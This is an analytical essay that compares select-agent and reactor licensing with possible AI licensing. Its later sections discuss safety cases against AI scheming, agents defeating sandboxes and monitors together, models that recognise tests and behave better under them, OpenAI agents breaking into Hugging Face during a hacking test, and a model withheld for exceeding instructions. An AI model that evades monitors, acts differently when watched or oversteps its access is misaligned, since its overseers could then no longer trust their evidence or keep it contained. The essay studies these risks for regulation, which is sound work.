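A list of dangerous organisms works best when people can get them only from nature or from another laboratory. In 2018 David Evans's team at the University of Alberta reported that it had built infectious horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a commercial supplier, and presented the work as vaccine research. Horsepox is not a select agent, so a laboratory doing the same work in the United States would not have needed a certificate for the virus.

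Smallpox is on the select-agent list, so anyone who built it from pieces of DNA would need a certificate to possess the result. The rules also cover genetically modified versions of listed agents and some genetic material, including nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus. But a short piece of viral DNA usually cannot produce a virus by itself. A buyer could therefore collect the pieces without any transfer that the program had to approve, and the register would have no record of them until someone had assembled the virus.

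One commenter on the latest revision asked the program to oversee nucleic acids that could be used, in whole or in part, to create select agents. The health department made no change, but it acknowledged that making such agents synthetically was becoming easier and promised to review the risk further. Another commenter wanted to replace the list with a risk-based system, arguing that the list could not keep up with engineered and unknown agents. The department replied that the statute requires a list, but said it might consider dividing the list into more tiers.

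The select-agent program has one way to cover organisms that nobody has made yet. In November 2021 it listed chimeric (hybrid) viruses made by adding virulence factors from the original SARS virus to the virus that causes Covid-19. The entry specifies a method rather than a particular organism, so it covers every virus made that way. But someone had to think of this combination first, and the entry might not cover a dangerous hybrid of two other viruses. The listing also shows that the program can add an agent without waiting for a full review.

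### Training compute as a quantity

Legislators regulating AI have mostly used numerical thresholds instead of lists. The thresholds below trigger duties such as testing and reporting, not a duty to hold a license, but a licensing statute would probably start from them.

| Law or proposal | Status | Training compute | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | More than 10^25 FLOP | No test |
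| California SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $100 million in training compute |
| California SB 53 | In force | More than 10^26 FLOP | Extra duties above $500 million in yearly revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Anthropic's framework (June 2026) | Proposal | "Very large" models | More than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or $1 billion in yearly AI research spending |

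A model above the European figure is presumed to pose a systemic risk, but the company may argue that it does not. The European Commission may also designate a model below the figure as a systemic risk on other grounds, such as its number of users. The figures for Anthropic come from Baker Botts, which attributes them to the company's framework, not to the text of its later draft bill.

A developer can estimate training compute before it starts. The usual formula multiplies the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) by the number of training tokens (the fragments of text it learns from), and then by 6. The 6 is there because each parameter takes part in about two arithmetic operations when the model processes a token and about four more when the training software works out how to adjust it. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only the active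 ones count. For a model with 10^12 active parameters and 2 × 10^13 tokens, the result is:

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP

This model is just above the American line. Suppose better methods then make training three times as efficient within a year. A developer could reach the same capability with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the American line but still above the European one. If efficiency kept improving at that rate, the same capability would take only about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP by the end of the third year, which is below the European line too. Neither line would then trigger a legal duty, although the model would be just as dangerous.

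The threshold can also cover too many models, because as computing gets cheaper, more companies can afford to use 10^26 FLOP on models that are no longer near the frontier. California's legislators added the $100 million test to SB 1047 for this reason. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that no research had identified 10^26 FLOP as a level at which catastrophe became likely. Most of the bill's supporters intended the figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

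### What training compute misses

Even an up-to-date threshold would miss some capable models, because developers can improve a model without a larger training run. One way is distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. The small model acquires some of the large model's abilities, but training it costs much less than developing those abilities did. The first version of New York's RAISE Act to pass the legislature also covered models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million.

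Developers also use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite estimates from early 2025 that training after the initial stage took 10% to 20% of total computing, up from about 1%, and report that many observers expected the share to rise. SB 53 counts the computing used in this later training, which makes the total more accurate. But the law treats all operations as equal, although one spent on reinforcement learning may add more capability than one spent on initial training.

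Finally, a model can improve without further training if it has more time to work on each question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, was an early example. Its smaller version, o1-mini, outperformed many frontier models at coding, and Ball and Ramakrishnan think it almost certainly fell below SB 1047's threshold. They cite a Microsoft paper that estimated o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, but warn that the figure may be wrong. By the formula above, a model of that size would need about 167 trillion training tokens to reach 10^26 FLOP, more than eight times as many as in the worked example.

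A threshold based on training compute would also invite legal disputes over what counts. A developer may restart a failed run from a saved copy, use another model to generate training data, or abandon an experiment that added nothing to the final model. The law has to specify whether the compute used in each case counts toward the total, and two states with the same threshold could set different rules. A company near the threshold would have a reason to choose the most favorable accounting.

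Despite these serious faults, compute still has some use as a trigger. The holder can calculate it in advance, as with a weight of uranium, which matters because the license has to come before the activity. But a given amount of compute does not correspond to a fixed level of danger as a given amount of uranium does, so legislators would have to revise the threshold often. The select-agent list shows how slowly an agency can make revisions even when a statute sets a deadline.

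### A measured capability

A capability trigger would require a license for any model that can do something dangerous, such as giving material help to someone making a biological weapon. This is more direct, but it can control only a model's release or further use. It cannot require permission for the training that produced the model, because nobody can test a model before it exists.

Ball and Ramakrishnan add that dangerous properties are likely to emerge during training, when they are hardest to measure. Experts disagree about which properties would be alarming and what would count as evidence of them. A capability trigger could also discourage developers from testing, because finding a dangerous ability would bring them under the law. If they test less, the public loses its main source of information about these models. Ball and Ramakrishnan would still consider a trigger for models that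 clearly show highly dangerous abilities, but they advise caution.

Two parts of the select-agent rules could reduce this incentive. Diagnostic laboratories do not need a certificate to test for listed agents, as long as they secure, destroy and report what they find. The rules for monkeypox virus also remove the benefit of not identifying a sample's variant. The program regulates only the more dangerous of the virus's two main variants, but common tests do not tell them apart, so the program treats a sample of unknown type as the regulated variant.

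An AI law could do the same by treating every model above a certain level of compute as dangerous until tests showed otherwise, which would give developers a reason to test. A laboratory can identify a variant of monkeypox once and rely on the answer, but a model that fails a task in testing may succeed later with better instructions, additional software or more time. A negative result would therefore have to expire, and the developer would have to repeat the tests after any major change.

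### Covering companies instead of models

Ketan Ramakrishnan and Dean Ball, who later joined the White House science office, propose to avoid most of these problems by making the developer itself the trigger. Their sample text covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. The figure is illustrative, and they say a law could instead count only spending on compute.

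The paper compares AI companies with drug makers and banks, and groups frontier developers with the banks. Regulators can approve a drug as a product because it changes little after it leaves the factory. A bank's products can become dangerous overnight if the bank is badly run, so many banking rules depend on features of the institution, such as its size. Frontier developers' models change constantly, and the safety of a widely used model depends on continuous monitoring by the company.

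Some dangers do not come from any single model. A company might fail to protect a research secret that would let a foreign rival build powerful models, or hire someone who sabotages its security systems. The paper also describes a hypothetical developer with two models, a highly capable one that knows nothing about making biological weapons and a weaker one that does. Each might be fairly safe alone, but not if they worked together. Regulators who examined models one at a time could miss this, and the law would also have to define when an updated model becomes a new one. A law that covered the company could simply require regular reports on everything the company trains, stores or uses, including unreleased models.

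A high spending threshold would exempt start-ups and let a small regulator concentrate on a few companies. The paper estimates that there are five to ten American frontier developers. It predicts that this group will change more slowly than the models do, so legislators would not need to revise a spending trigger as often as one based on models.

The obvious way to evade such a law is to divide the spending among several subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, for example through the common-control tests in banking law. An attempt would also be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. This answer is convincing for the largest developers, whose finances already attract a lot of attention.

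A developer that used a powerful model only inside the company might have almost no revenue, so a revenue test would miss it even though outsiders know least about such models. A spending test would cover that developer, but the one in the sample text counts only spending in the previous and current years. A company that cut its research budget below $1 billion would no longer be covered after a year, even if it still held the weights of a dangerous model. Reactor and select-agent law avoid this problem because the duty lasts as long as possession does. An AI law could do the same by keeping a developer covered until it had destroyed its most capable models or transferred them to another covered company.

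The hardest objection is that a small company, or a single person, may one day be able to do great harm with a cheap model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their trigger would not be enough in that case, though they think the largest developers would still need their own rules. They admit they have no very good answer for small companies and individuals. They say strict rules on who may possess a powerful model might become necessary, as happened with anthrax, but warn that such rules would threaten personal liberty and might not work without close cooperation between countries.

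## How a reactor applicant proves safety, and what an AI developer could show

To get a license, a reactor applicant has to show in a large written file that its reactor will be safe, and the NRC's engineers examine that file for themselves. An AI developer could produce much of a similar file, but it would struggle to show how often its model will fail.

### From the first meeting to the operating license

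Most applicants meet with NRC staff before they apply. In these optional meetings, a company can learn which features of its design will raise difficulties before it pays for the full analysis.

The central document in the application is the safety analysis report, which describes the site, the design, the accidents the plant might suffer, and the calculated consequences of each accident. NRC staff send the applicant written questions about the report, and the applicant answers with more analysis or test data.

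Failing to answer these questions adequately can end an application. Oklo, which is developing a very small reactor, applied with a simpler safety analysis than the method the industry and the Energy Department had worked out for new designs. According to the National Academies, the NRC stopped its review because Oklo had not responded adequately to requests for information, though the company could apply again. The NRC could stop the review without finding the reactor dangerous because Oklo had to show that it was safe.

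The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, an independent expert committee, gives a second opinion. The Atomic Energy Commission overrode its doubts about Fermi 1. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a rule published on 17 November would limit the committee to the reviews that the NRC thinks the statute requires, and focus it on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues. The NRC would no longer have to send it license renewal applications. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections by 17 December. The committee would still review first-of-a-kind designs, and most frontier AI models would probably count as first of a kind.

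The NRC also reviews the plant's effects on the environment, in more detail when they could be more serious. In July it proposed to confine these reviews mainly to radiation, leaving out matters such as dust, noise and ordinary water pollution, according to Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Sweeping NEPA Overhaul* (2026). Opponents of a plant may contest the application at a hearing. If the application passes the reviews and any hearing, the NRC issues the permit or license.

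### Four sets of rules

The order of these steps depends on which part of the NRC's regulations the applicant chooses. Under Part 50, the older route, the applicant first gets a construction permit, which requires only a general description of the reactor. It applies for an operating license during construction and may not load fuel without one. The applicant can start building early, but it risks having to rebuild parts of a nearly finished plant if the NRC objects to the final design.

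Part 52, which dates from the late 1980s, combines the two permissions in one license. The license lists the inspections and tests that the finished plant must pass before it loads fuel, so the company knows the conditions before it builds. But the company must settle the design early. Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the first American reactors built under Part 52, were long delayed, and the National Academies attribute part of the delay to design changes that became necessary during construction.

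The NRC approved Part 53 on 25 March 2026 as an optional licensing route for reactors of any type. Applicants propose their own measures of risk and show how the design meets them, whereas the older rules are more prescriptive (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). This freedom requires more analysis, because the applicant needs a robust model of the risks (Beveridge & Diamond, *NRC Finalizes New Optional Licensing Framework for Advanced Reactors*, 2026).

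The proposed Part 57 is for small reactors whose worst accident would do little harm. According to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors* (2026), an applicant would have to show that an accident would expose someone at the site boundary to no more than 1 rem of radiation, about what an average American receives from all sources in a year and a half. The reactor could hold no more than 10 metric tons of fuel.

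| Route | Form of permission | Role of probability calculations | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part 50 | Construction permit, then operating license | Supplement fixed rules | In force |
| Part 52 | Combined license, with tests before fuel loading | Supplement fixed rules | In force |
| Part 53 | Either form | Central | In force since 29 April 2026 |
| Part 57 | Approvals that can cover fleets of identical reactors | Optional if a worst-case analysis meets the dose limit | Proposed in April 2026; final rule planned for January 2027 |

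The NRC also proposed a 553-page revision of its main licensing rules in July 2026. *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) reports that the agency wants to remove "unnecessary conservatism" and issue the final rule around the end of the year.

### What counts as safe enough

Applicants on all these routes must meet the same legal standard, reasonable assurance of adequate protection. The statute does not define it numerically. In practice, a plant that meets the NRC's regulations is presumed safe enough, but the NRC can demand more if it finds a gap in them. The NRC can order changes necessary for adequate protection without weighing the cost, but to require improvements beyond that level, it must show that the benefits justify the expense.

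The regulations are based on defense in depth, the use of several independent layers of protection so that safety never depends on a single layer. In a conventional reactor, metal tubes hold the fuel, a steel vessel holds the tubes, and a reinforced concrete building surrounds the vessel. Backup pumps and emergency plans add further layers.

To test the layers on paper, applicants analyze design-basis accidents, which the plant's safety equipment must be able to handle. One is the sudden break of the largest cooling pipe. The applicant must show that the emergency cooling system would keep the metal around the fuel below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C), even if one important component of the system also failed. The traditional calculation builds in a margin for error by assuming that the reactor was running at 102% of its licensed power when the pipe broke, and that the fuel gives off 20% more leftover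 heat than a standard estimate.

This kind of analysis does not estimate how likely the accident is, and it can miss a chain of small failures that is more likely than a single large pipe break. Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) estimates how often each chain of failures would occur.

### A small event tree

Engineers carry out part of a PRA with an event tree, which starts from something going wrong and branches each time a safety system either works or fails. Suppose that a plant loses its normal cooling once in 100 years, and that it has two backup systems, A and B, each of which fails once in 100 demands. (The numbers are invented.) There are three outcomes:

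- A works: 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099 a year. The core is safe.
- A fails and B works: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.000099 a year. The core is safe.
- A and B both fail: 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001 a year. The core is damaged.

The core damage frequency from this cause is therefore 10^-6 a year, or one accident per million years of operation. The NRC's benchmark is 10^-4 a year from all causes together, so this result would look excellent.

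The calculation is valid only if A and B fail independently. Suppose that a tenth of each system's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a maintenance crew making the same mistake on both. The chance that both fail is then 0.001 from the shared cause, plus 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 from separate failures. Multiplying by 0.01 gives about 1.1 × 10^-5 a year, eleven times the first answer, although neither system has become less reliable.

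Core damage is much more likely if the initiating event also disables the backups. If a flood occurs once in 100 years and disables both backup systems because they are in the same basement, core damage also occurs once in 100 years. At Fukushima in 2011, the earthquake cut off outside power and the tsunami then flooded most of the emergency generators. Analysts can include shared causes of failure in a PRA, but only those they think of.

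The method lets engineers estimate the risk of a very rare accident without watching a reactor for a million years. About 300 tests without a failure are enough to support a claim that one backup system fails at most 1 time in 100. The operating record of the whole industry shows how often plants lose cooling. Engineers combine this evidence to estimate how likely the accident is, and the estimate is only as good as their knowledge of how the parts interact.

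### What would go in the file for an AI model

The AI equivalent of a safety analysis report is a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe when it answers questions may not be safe when it can run code on a company's network.

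A safety case for a frontier model would first specify the model, its tools and safeguards, and its intended users. It would then state a claim, such as that the model will not materially help anyone make a biological weapon. The developer would break this into smaller claims and support each with evidence, including training records, test results and outside experts' attempts to defeat the safeguards. It would also need to set operating limits and list the changes, such as further training, that would require a new review.

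The simplest safety argument is that the model cannot cause the harm. This resembles the worst-case analysis under Part 57, because if the model's worst behavior would do little damage, the developer need not estimate how often it would misbehave. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) accepts that capability tests may be enough for weaker models but expects stronger ones to need other arguments.

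*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) describes three arguments a developer could make about the danger that a model will scheme, or secretly pursue goals its developer did not intend. The developer could argue that the model is unable to scheme, that it could not do serious harm by scheming, or that the safeguards would stop it even if it tried. The third argument is closest to defense in depth.

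A developer could also argue that the model does not want to cause harm. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) considers an AI agent trained through debate, a method in which AI systems argue about an answer and a judge rewards the more convincing one. Its argument has four claims:

1. The agent has become good at debating.
2. An agent that debates well is mostly honest.
3. It will not become much less honest after deployment.
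4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

A developer can measure the first claim fairly directly, but the second depends on unfinished theory, and the paper lists open problems that researchers would have to solve before the whole argument was convincing. All four claims have to hold, so if a regulator were 90% sure of each, and its doubts about them were unrelated, it could be only about 66% sure of all four (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66), which would not be enough for a reactor applicant to get a license.

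A two-step license like Part 50's would suit AI better than a single decision before training. The developer would describe its plans, security and containment before training, then submit evidence from the finished model before deployment. The regulator could still borrow from Part 52 by fixing the tests and pass marks before training starts, so that a developer with a disappointing model could not argue for easier ones.

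### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI has begun to write documents of this kind for itself. In July 2026 its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. On 28 September OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

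The guidelines combine three kinds of protection, according to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Developers should avoid rewarding a model for cheating during training. They should contain it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, and attack the sandbox with partly trained versions of the model to find gaps. They should also monitor the model's actions with a system that can pause a run automatically. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment.

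OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the approach to later stages. A model now needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before customers get it. The company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did worse than its predecessor in tests of honesty and was more inclined to exceed its instructions, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* by Zvi, who writes a newsletter on AI. Zvi thinks the September guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out in full, but doubts whether they would be enough.

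The main difference from a license application is that no public body reviews the file. OpenAI's decisions may go to an internal advisory group, with oversight from a committee of its foundation's board, and OpenAI can rewrite its guidelines at any time.

The event tree also exposes a weakness in layered protection for AI. Suppose a sandbox fails to contain a model once in 100 escape attempts, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. Together they let through 1 attempt in 10,000 only if they fail independently. But an agent clever enough to escape the sandbox is probably also better than average at deceiving the monitor, so its ability is a shared cause of failure. Unlike a flood that disables a reactor's pumps, a capable agent may also search for weaknesses the layers share.

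### How many clean tests are enough

AI developers cannot yet build up a failure rate from the known reliability of a model's parts, so they have to test the whole model. If it fails with probability *p* in each trial, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance equal to 5%:

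(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

A developer needs about 30,000 trials without a failure to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 10,000, or about 47,000 trials if one fails. Even that rate may not be reassuring, because if customers gave the model a million tasks a day, it would fail 100 times a day.

A developer can easily put 30,000 short questions to a model. But if each trial is a ten-hour programming task, the tests take 300,000 hours to run, and a person or an automated system has to check the results for subtle misbehavior. The trials also have to be independent. If a developer makes 30,000 tests by rewording 300 scenarios 100 times each, the evidence may be worth little more than 300 trials, which would support a claimed failure rate no lower than 1 in 100.

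Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher quoted in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, says that thinking about safety cases brings up problems such as failures too rare to appear in testing but common enough to occur in deployment.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in new ways when employees began to use it. OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on these failures, which the existing tests had not captured. It found that a model that did better on the new tests also behaved more safely in use. This is good evidence that realistic tests help, but OpenAI learned what to test only after the failures happened.

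### Models that recognize tests

The tests are even less informative if the model can detect that it is being tested. In 2025 Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and humans scored 0.92. The experiment asked the models directly whether they were seeing a test, and didn't measure whether recognizing one changed their behavior.

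Anthropic found some evidence of the second point when it examined Claude Sonnet 4.5 later that year. When its researchers suppressed patterns inside the model associated with recognizing a test, the model misbehaved more in some cases. In February 2026 the International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by about 30 governments, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use. OpenAI's September guidelines recommend tracking how often this happens during training and setting a level that would block further progress.

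A pump runs the same whether or not an inspector is watching, but an AI model may recognize a test and behave better than it would in real use. This could undermine most of the safety evidence in a developer's application. Suppose a model recognizes 90% of tests and always behaves well in those. Of 30,000 trials without a failure, only 3,000 provide evidence about its behavior in real use, so the lowest failure rate the developer can support rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. If the model recognizes every test, no number of trials can show how it behaves in real use.

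### Licensing on margins

Supporters of AI licensing can reply that the first reactors were also licensed without failure rates. The first full probabilistic risk assessment of American reactors appeared in 1975, when dozens of plants were already running. Until then regulators relied on engineering judgment, design-basis accidents and generous safety margins. An AI regulator could start the same way and add probabilities when the science allowed.

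A safety margin can make licensing possible without precise numbers, but setting one requires some knowledge of the quantity. Nuclear engineers in the 1970s could add 20% to their estimate of the fuel's leftover heat because physicists had measured that heat and knew roughly how wrong they might be. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much more dangerous a model might be than it appears in tests.

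An AI developer could build in some safety margins without precisely forecasting a model's behavior. It can apply the safeguards meant for a dangerous model before it has proof that the model is dangerous. OpenAI did so in August, when it required its strictest security for work on its Astra models because they "may have a critical level of cyber capability". A developer can also contain a model more tightly than the tests seem to require, for example by giving it no live internet access during training. Both measures take time and money.

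A developer could also add a margin by increasing scale gradually. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run in August while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. A regulator could require this by limiting how much more computing each run may use than the last run the regulator reviewed. The limit would help only if dangerous abilities grew fairly steadily with scale, but OpenAI warns of "emergent complexity at each new level of AI capability".

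## How a select-agent laboratory is registered and its staff cleared

An application to hold a dangerous pathogen focuses more on the people who will handle it and the rooms and freezers where it will be kept than on the microbe, because experts already know what the microbe can do. A reactor application, by comparison, is mostly about the reactor itself. Suppose a university laboratory wants to study *Yersinia pestis*, the bacterium that causes plague.

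### The application

The university sends the CDC a form that lists the rooms, the agents, the planned work and everyone who will have access. It must also name a Responsible Official, someone with the authority to make the laboratory follow the rules. *Select Agents and Toxins*, the eCFR's online text of the regulation, requires the university to notify the government immediately if this person leaves. The university may keep working with the bacterium only if it appoints a government-approved replacement. An AI license could easily copy this requirement, but the official would be of little use unless they could overrule the people who want to launch a model.

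The laboratory also writes three plans. The eCFR's *Biosafety* requires a biosafety plan that matches the risk of the agent. The security plan covers matters such as keys, visitors, computer systems and cleaners. The incident response plan explains what staff will do in an emergency. CustomsMobile, a website that reproduces the parallel Department of Agriculture rule, lists some of the plan's contents, such as lines of authority, first aid, evacuation routes, decontamination and coordination with local emergency services. Staff must rehearse the plans at least once a year.

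If the laboratory passes inspection, the university gets a certificate covering one physical location and specific agents and activities. The certificate lasts at most three years, and the laboratory needs approval to change the location, agents or activities. In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program approved 960 amendments, about four for each registered entity, and more than half of them modified the planned work. Frontier developers change their models and experiments much more often, so an AI regulator that required approval for every change would soon have a long backlog.

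The program's treatment of "restricted experiments" may be a better model. Even a registered laboratory needs separate approval for a few kinds of work, such as making a pathogen resistant to a drug when this could compromise control of the disease. The program received two such requests in 2024, both for work on botulinum toxin, and approved both. An AI license could permit a developer to train models generally but require separate approval for a short list of dangerous projects, such as training a model specifically to break into computer systems.

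Registration can take years. The program had 15 new applications under review in 2024, and 12 of them dated from earlier years. Two had been pending since 2019. The program approved one of these, and the applicant withdrew the other. The figures do not show how much of the delay came from the program's reviews and how much from the applicants, some of whom may still have been building their laboratories.

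### The FBI check

Everyone needs clearance before getting access to the plague bacterium. Access includes being able to get hold of the bacterium, even for someone who never works with it. The FBI checks each name against electronic records for anything that would make the person a "restricted person" under federal law, such as a conviction or indictment for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, illegal presence in the United States or certain formal findings of mental illness. Clearance lasts three years.

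The FBI also checks the Responsible Official and, at private institutions, the institution itself and whoever owns or controls it. The government can refuse a registration if a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects any of them of involvement in terrorism or of being an agent of a foreign power. At public universities and government agencies, the FBI checks only the staff.

In 2024 the program granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and refused 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country illegally, six had serious convictions and three used drugs unlawfully. Four people appealed and lost. Refusals have stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015. The number may be low because people with disqualifying records seldom apply, or because employers have already rejected them. It is weak evidence of whether the check would catch someone who planned to misuse a pathogen,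 because such a person may have a clean record.

### Tier 1

The plague bacterium is one of the Tier 1 agents, which the program considers the most dangerous if deliberately misused. The government created this tier in the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). At the end of 2024, 119 entities were approved to hold Tier 1 agents, so the stricter rules apply to about half the entities in the program.

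In addition to the FBI check, the laboratory must assess whether a person is suitable before giving them access to a Tier 1 agent, and must keep assessing them for as long as they have access. Staff must report changes in their own lives that could affect safety or security, as well as worrying behavior by colleagues. The rule lets each laboratory design its own assessment, so the quality of the assessment depends on the laboratory.

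The Tier 1 rules also require more protection for the building. At least three barriers must each delay an intruder, and an alarm system must cover the registered rooms whenever they are empty. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, unless the barriers would delay an intruder until they arrive. The rules do not generally require two people to be present when someone handles an agent, although a laboratory may choose to require it.

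The value of the suitability assessments is uncertain. In 2009 the federal National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity advised against a mandatory national reliability program for select-agent workers because it found little evidence that such programs could predict who would become a threat. The 2012 rule still made employers responsible for judging suitability.

### Inspections, transfers and accidents

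Inspectors return before each renewal and may also visit unannounced. In 2024, the latest year with a full edition of the CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports*, the CDC carried out 119 inspections, the Department of Agriculture 24 and the two together 53, for a total of 196. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's summary of its 2025 reporting times, it issued 164 final inspection reports to laboratories in an average of 19 business days each, and met its 30-day target in 88% of cases.

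Another laboratory that wants a sample of the university's plague bacteria must have its own registration for that agent, and the program must approve the shipment first. The recipient must then confirm that the package arrived, or report it if it is overdue. About a third of the transfers the program approved in 2024 came from senders with no registration of their own. Most of those were imports, and the rest followed the discovery of a listed agent in a diagnostic sample.

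Transfer approval works only if people declare what they are carrying. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged two scientists from a high-containment government laboratory in Montana with smuggling samples from the Republic of Congo and lying about them. Drew's *Two NIH scientists in Montana charged with ‘smuggling’ virus* reports that border officers at Detroit's airport found 113 vials in a cooler. The FBI tested 20 of them and found monkeypox DNA in 17, but judged the material inactivated and non-infectious. Scientists interviewed for The Spokesman-Review's *American scientists see prosecutions as part of federal campaign against them* thought any offense was over paperwork and had endangered nobody. The charges are unproven and concern import rules more than the select-agent program, but officers found the vials because they thought one of the travelers looked nervous, not because of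 a discrepancy in an inventory.

A laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release. A release includes any accident that exposes a worker, such as a needlestick or a bite from an infected animal, even if nothing leaves the building. In 2024 the program received 273 reports of releases, nine of losses and none of theft. It referred 14 security matters to the FBI, including the nine losses, a trespasser who did not get into the registered rooms, and a suspicious email.

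Of the 273 reports of releases, 190 came from unregistered laboratories, where staff usually handle a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. After the year's releases, 945 people received medical monitoring or treatment, 876 of them at unregistered laboratories. None fell ill. An AI reporting rule that applied only to licensed developers could miss a similarly large share of incidents, because customers will run the models in places that no regulator has inspected.

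### Counting uranium, vials and copies

A plant that processes uranium can check for theft by adding up what it has. It takes the opening stock, adds what came in, subtracts what went out, and subtracts what it can measure at the end. Suppose that a plant begins the year with 500 kg, receives 100 kg, ships 90 kg and finishes with 509.2 kg:

500 + 100 − 90 − 509.2 = 0.8 kg missing

If the uncertainty in these measurements (one standard deviation) is 0.3 kg, a gap this large would seldom arise by chance, so someone should investigate. If the uncertainty is 1 kg, the gap means very little, which is a real weakness at plants that handle large quantities. But the calculation makes sense because uranium does not multiply, so any amount stolen reduces what the plant has left.

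A thief can steal a microbe by touching a wire loop to a culture, carrying away a trace too small to notice, and growing it elsewhere. If a bacterium divides every 30 minutes under good conditions, one cell can become about a billion (2^30) in 15 hours. The laboratory would still have every vial on its list, so counting vials can reveal that a whole vial is missing but can't prove that no microbes were taken.

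The regulation requires an inventory of agents in long-term storage, such as vials in a freezer, but does not require staff to count the organisms in a culture they are using. Unlike organisms, toxins such as ricin can't reproduce, so the rules track them by the milligram, much as nuclear rules track material by the gram. Inventory discrepancies are poor evidence of theft. Of the nine losses in 2024, the laboratory recovered one, and the program attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as forgetting to update the list after using or destroying a vial.

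Model weights pose the same problem as pathogens, because a thief can copy them without changing the original file, and the copy does not have to be grown first. A regulator could still use a register of authorized copies to identify which data centers to inspect, but even a complete register would not rule out unauthorized copies.

The size of a model file gives a developer one advantage over a laboratory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes. Sending it over a connection of one gigabit a second would take about four and a half hours. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 megabits a second, it would take more than 18 days, which gives security staff time to notice. The limit helps less against someone who can walk out with a hard drive or split the file among several connections.

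### The anthrax letters

Because inventory counts cannot rule out theft, the program relies heavily on choosing trustworthy staff. The anthrax letters of 2001 are the most serious test of this approach, although they predate the present rules.

The FBI and the Justice Department concluded in 2010 that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's research institute at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone in the 2001 anthrax mailings. Ivins researched anthrax vaccines and had the clearance his job required. He killed himself in 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges, so no court tested the case against him.

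The scientific part of the case depended on a flask of spores in Ivins's care. Spores from the letters included several unusual genetic variants. Investigators gathered more than 1,000 samples of the same strain from laboratories and looked for four of these variants. They found all four in only eight samples, and traced all eight back to the flask. They also relied on other evidence, such as records showing that Ivins had spent unusually long evenings alone in the laboratory shortly before the mailings.

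In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the science at the FBI's request and found it weaker than the government had suggested. The genetic results were consistent with a link to the flask but did not prove one, because the same variants could have appeared independently in another culture and there were problems with how laboratories had selected and submitted their samples. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores came from. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, and the Justice Department replied that its case rested on the investigation as a whole.

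The committee also found that the spores in the letters had not come straight from the flask, so someone must have grown them in at least one further step. If the flask was the original source, the sender needed only a small amount from it, and measuring what remained would not have revealed the theft.

If the FBI was right that Ivins mailed the anthrax letters, screening failed badly. He had a long psychiatric history, and in 2011 a panel of behavioral experts with access to his medical records found that it should have disqualified him. The Army could have learned much of it by following up on what was already in his records. The panel knew what Ivins was accused of, so the warning signs may have looked clearer to it than they would have to an employer. But the FBI's present check might not have stopped him either. It covers formal records such as convictions, and Ivins kept his access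 for several years after the checks began in 2003.

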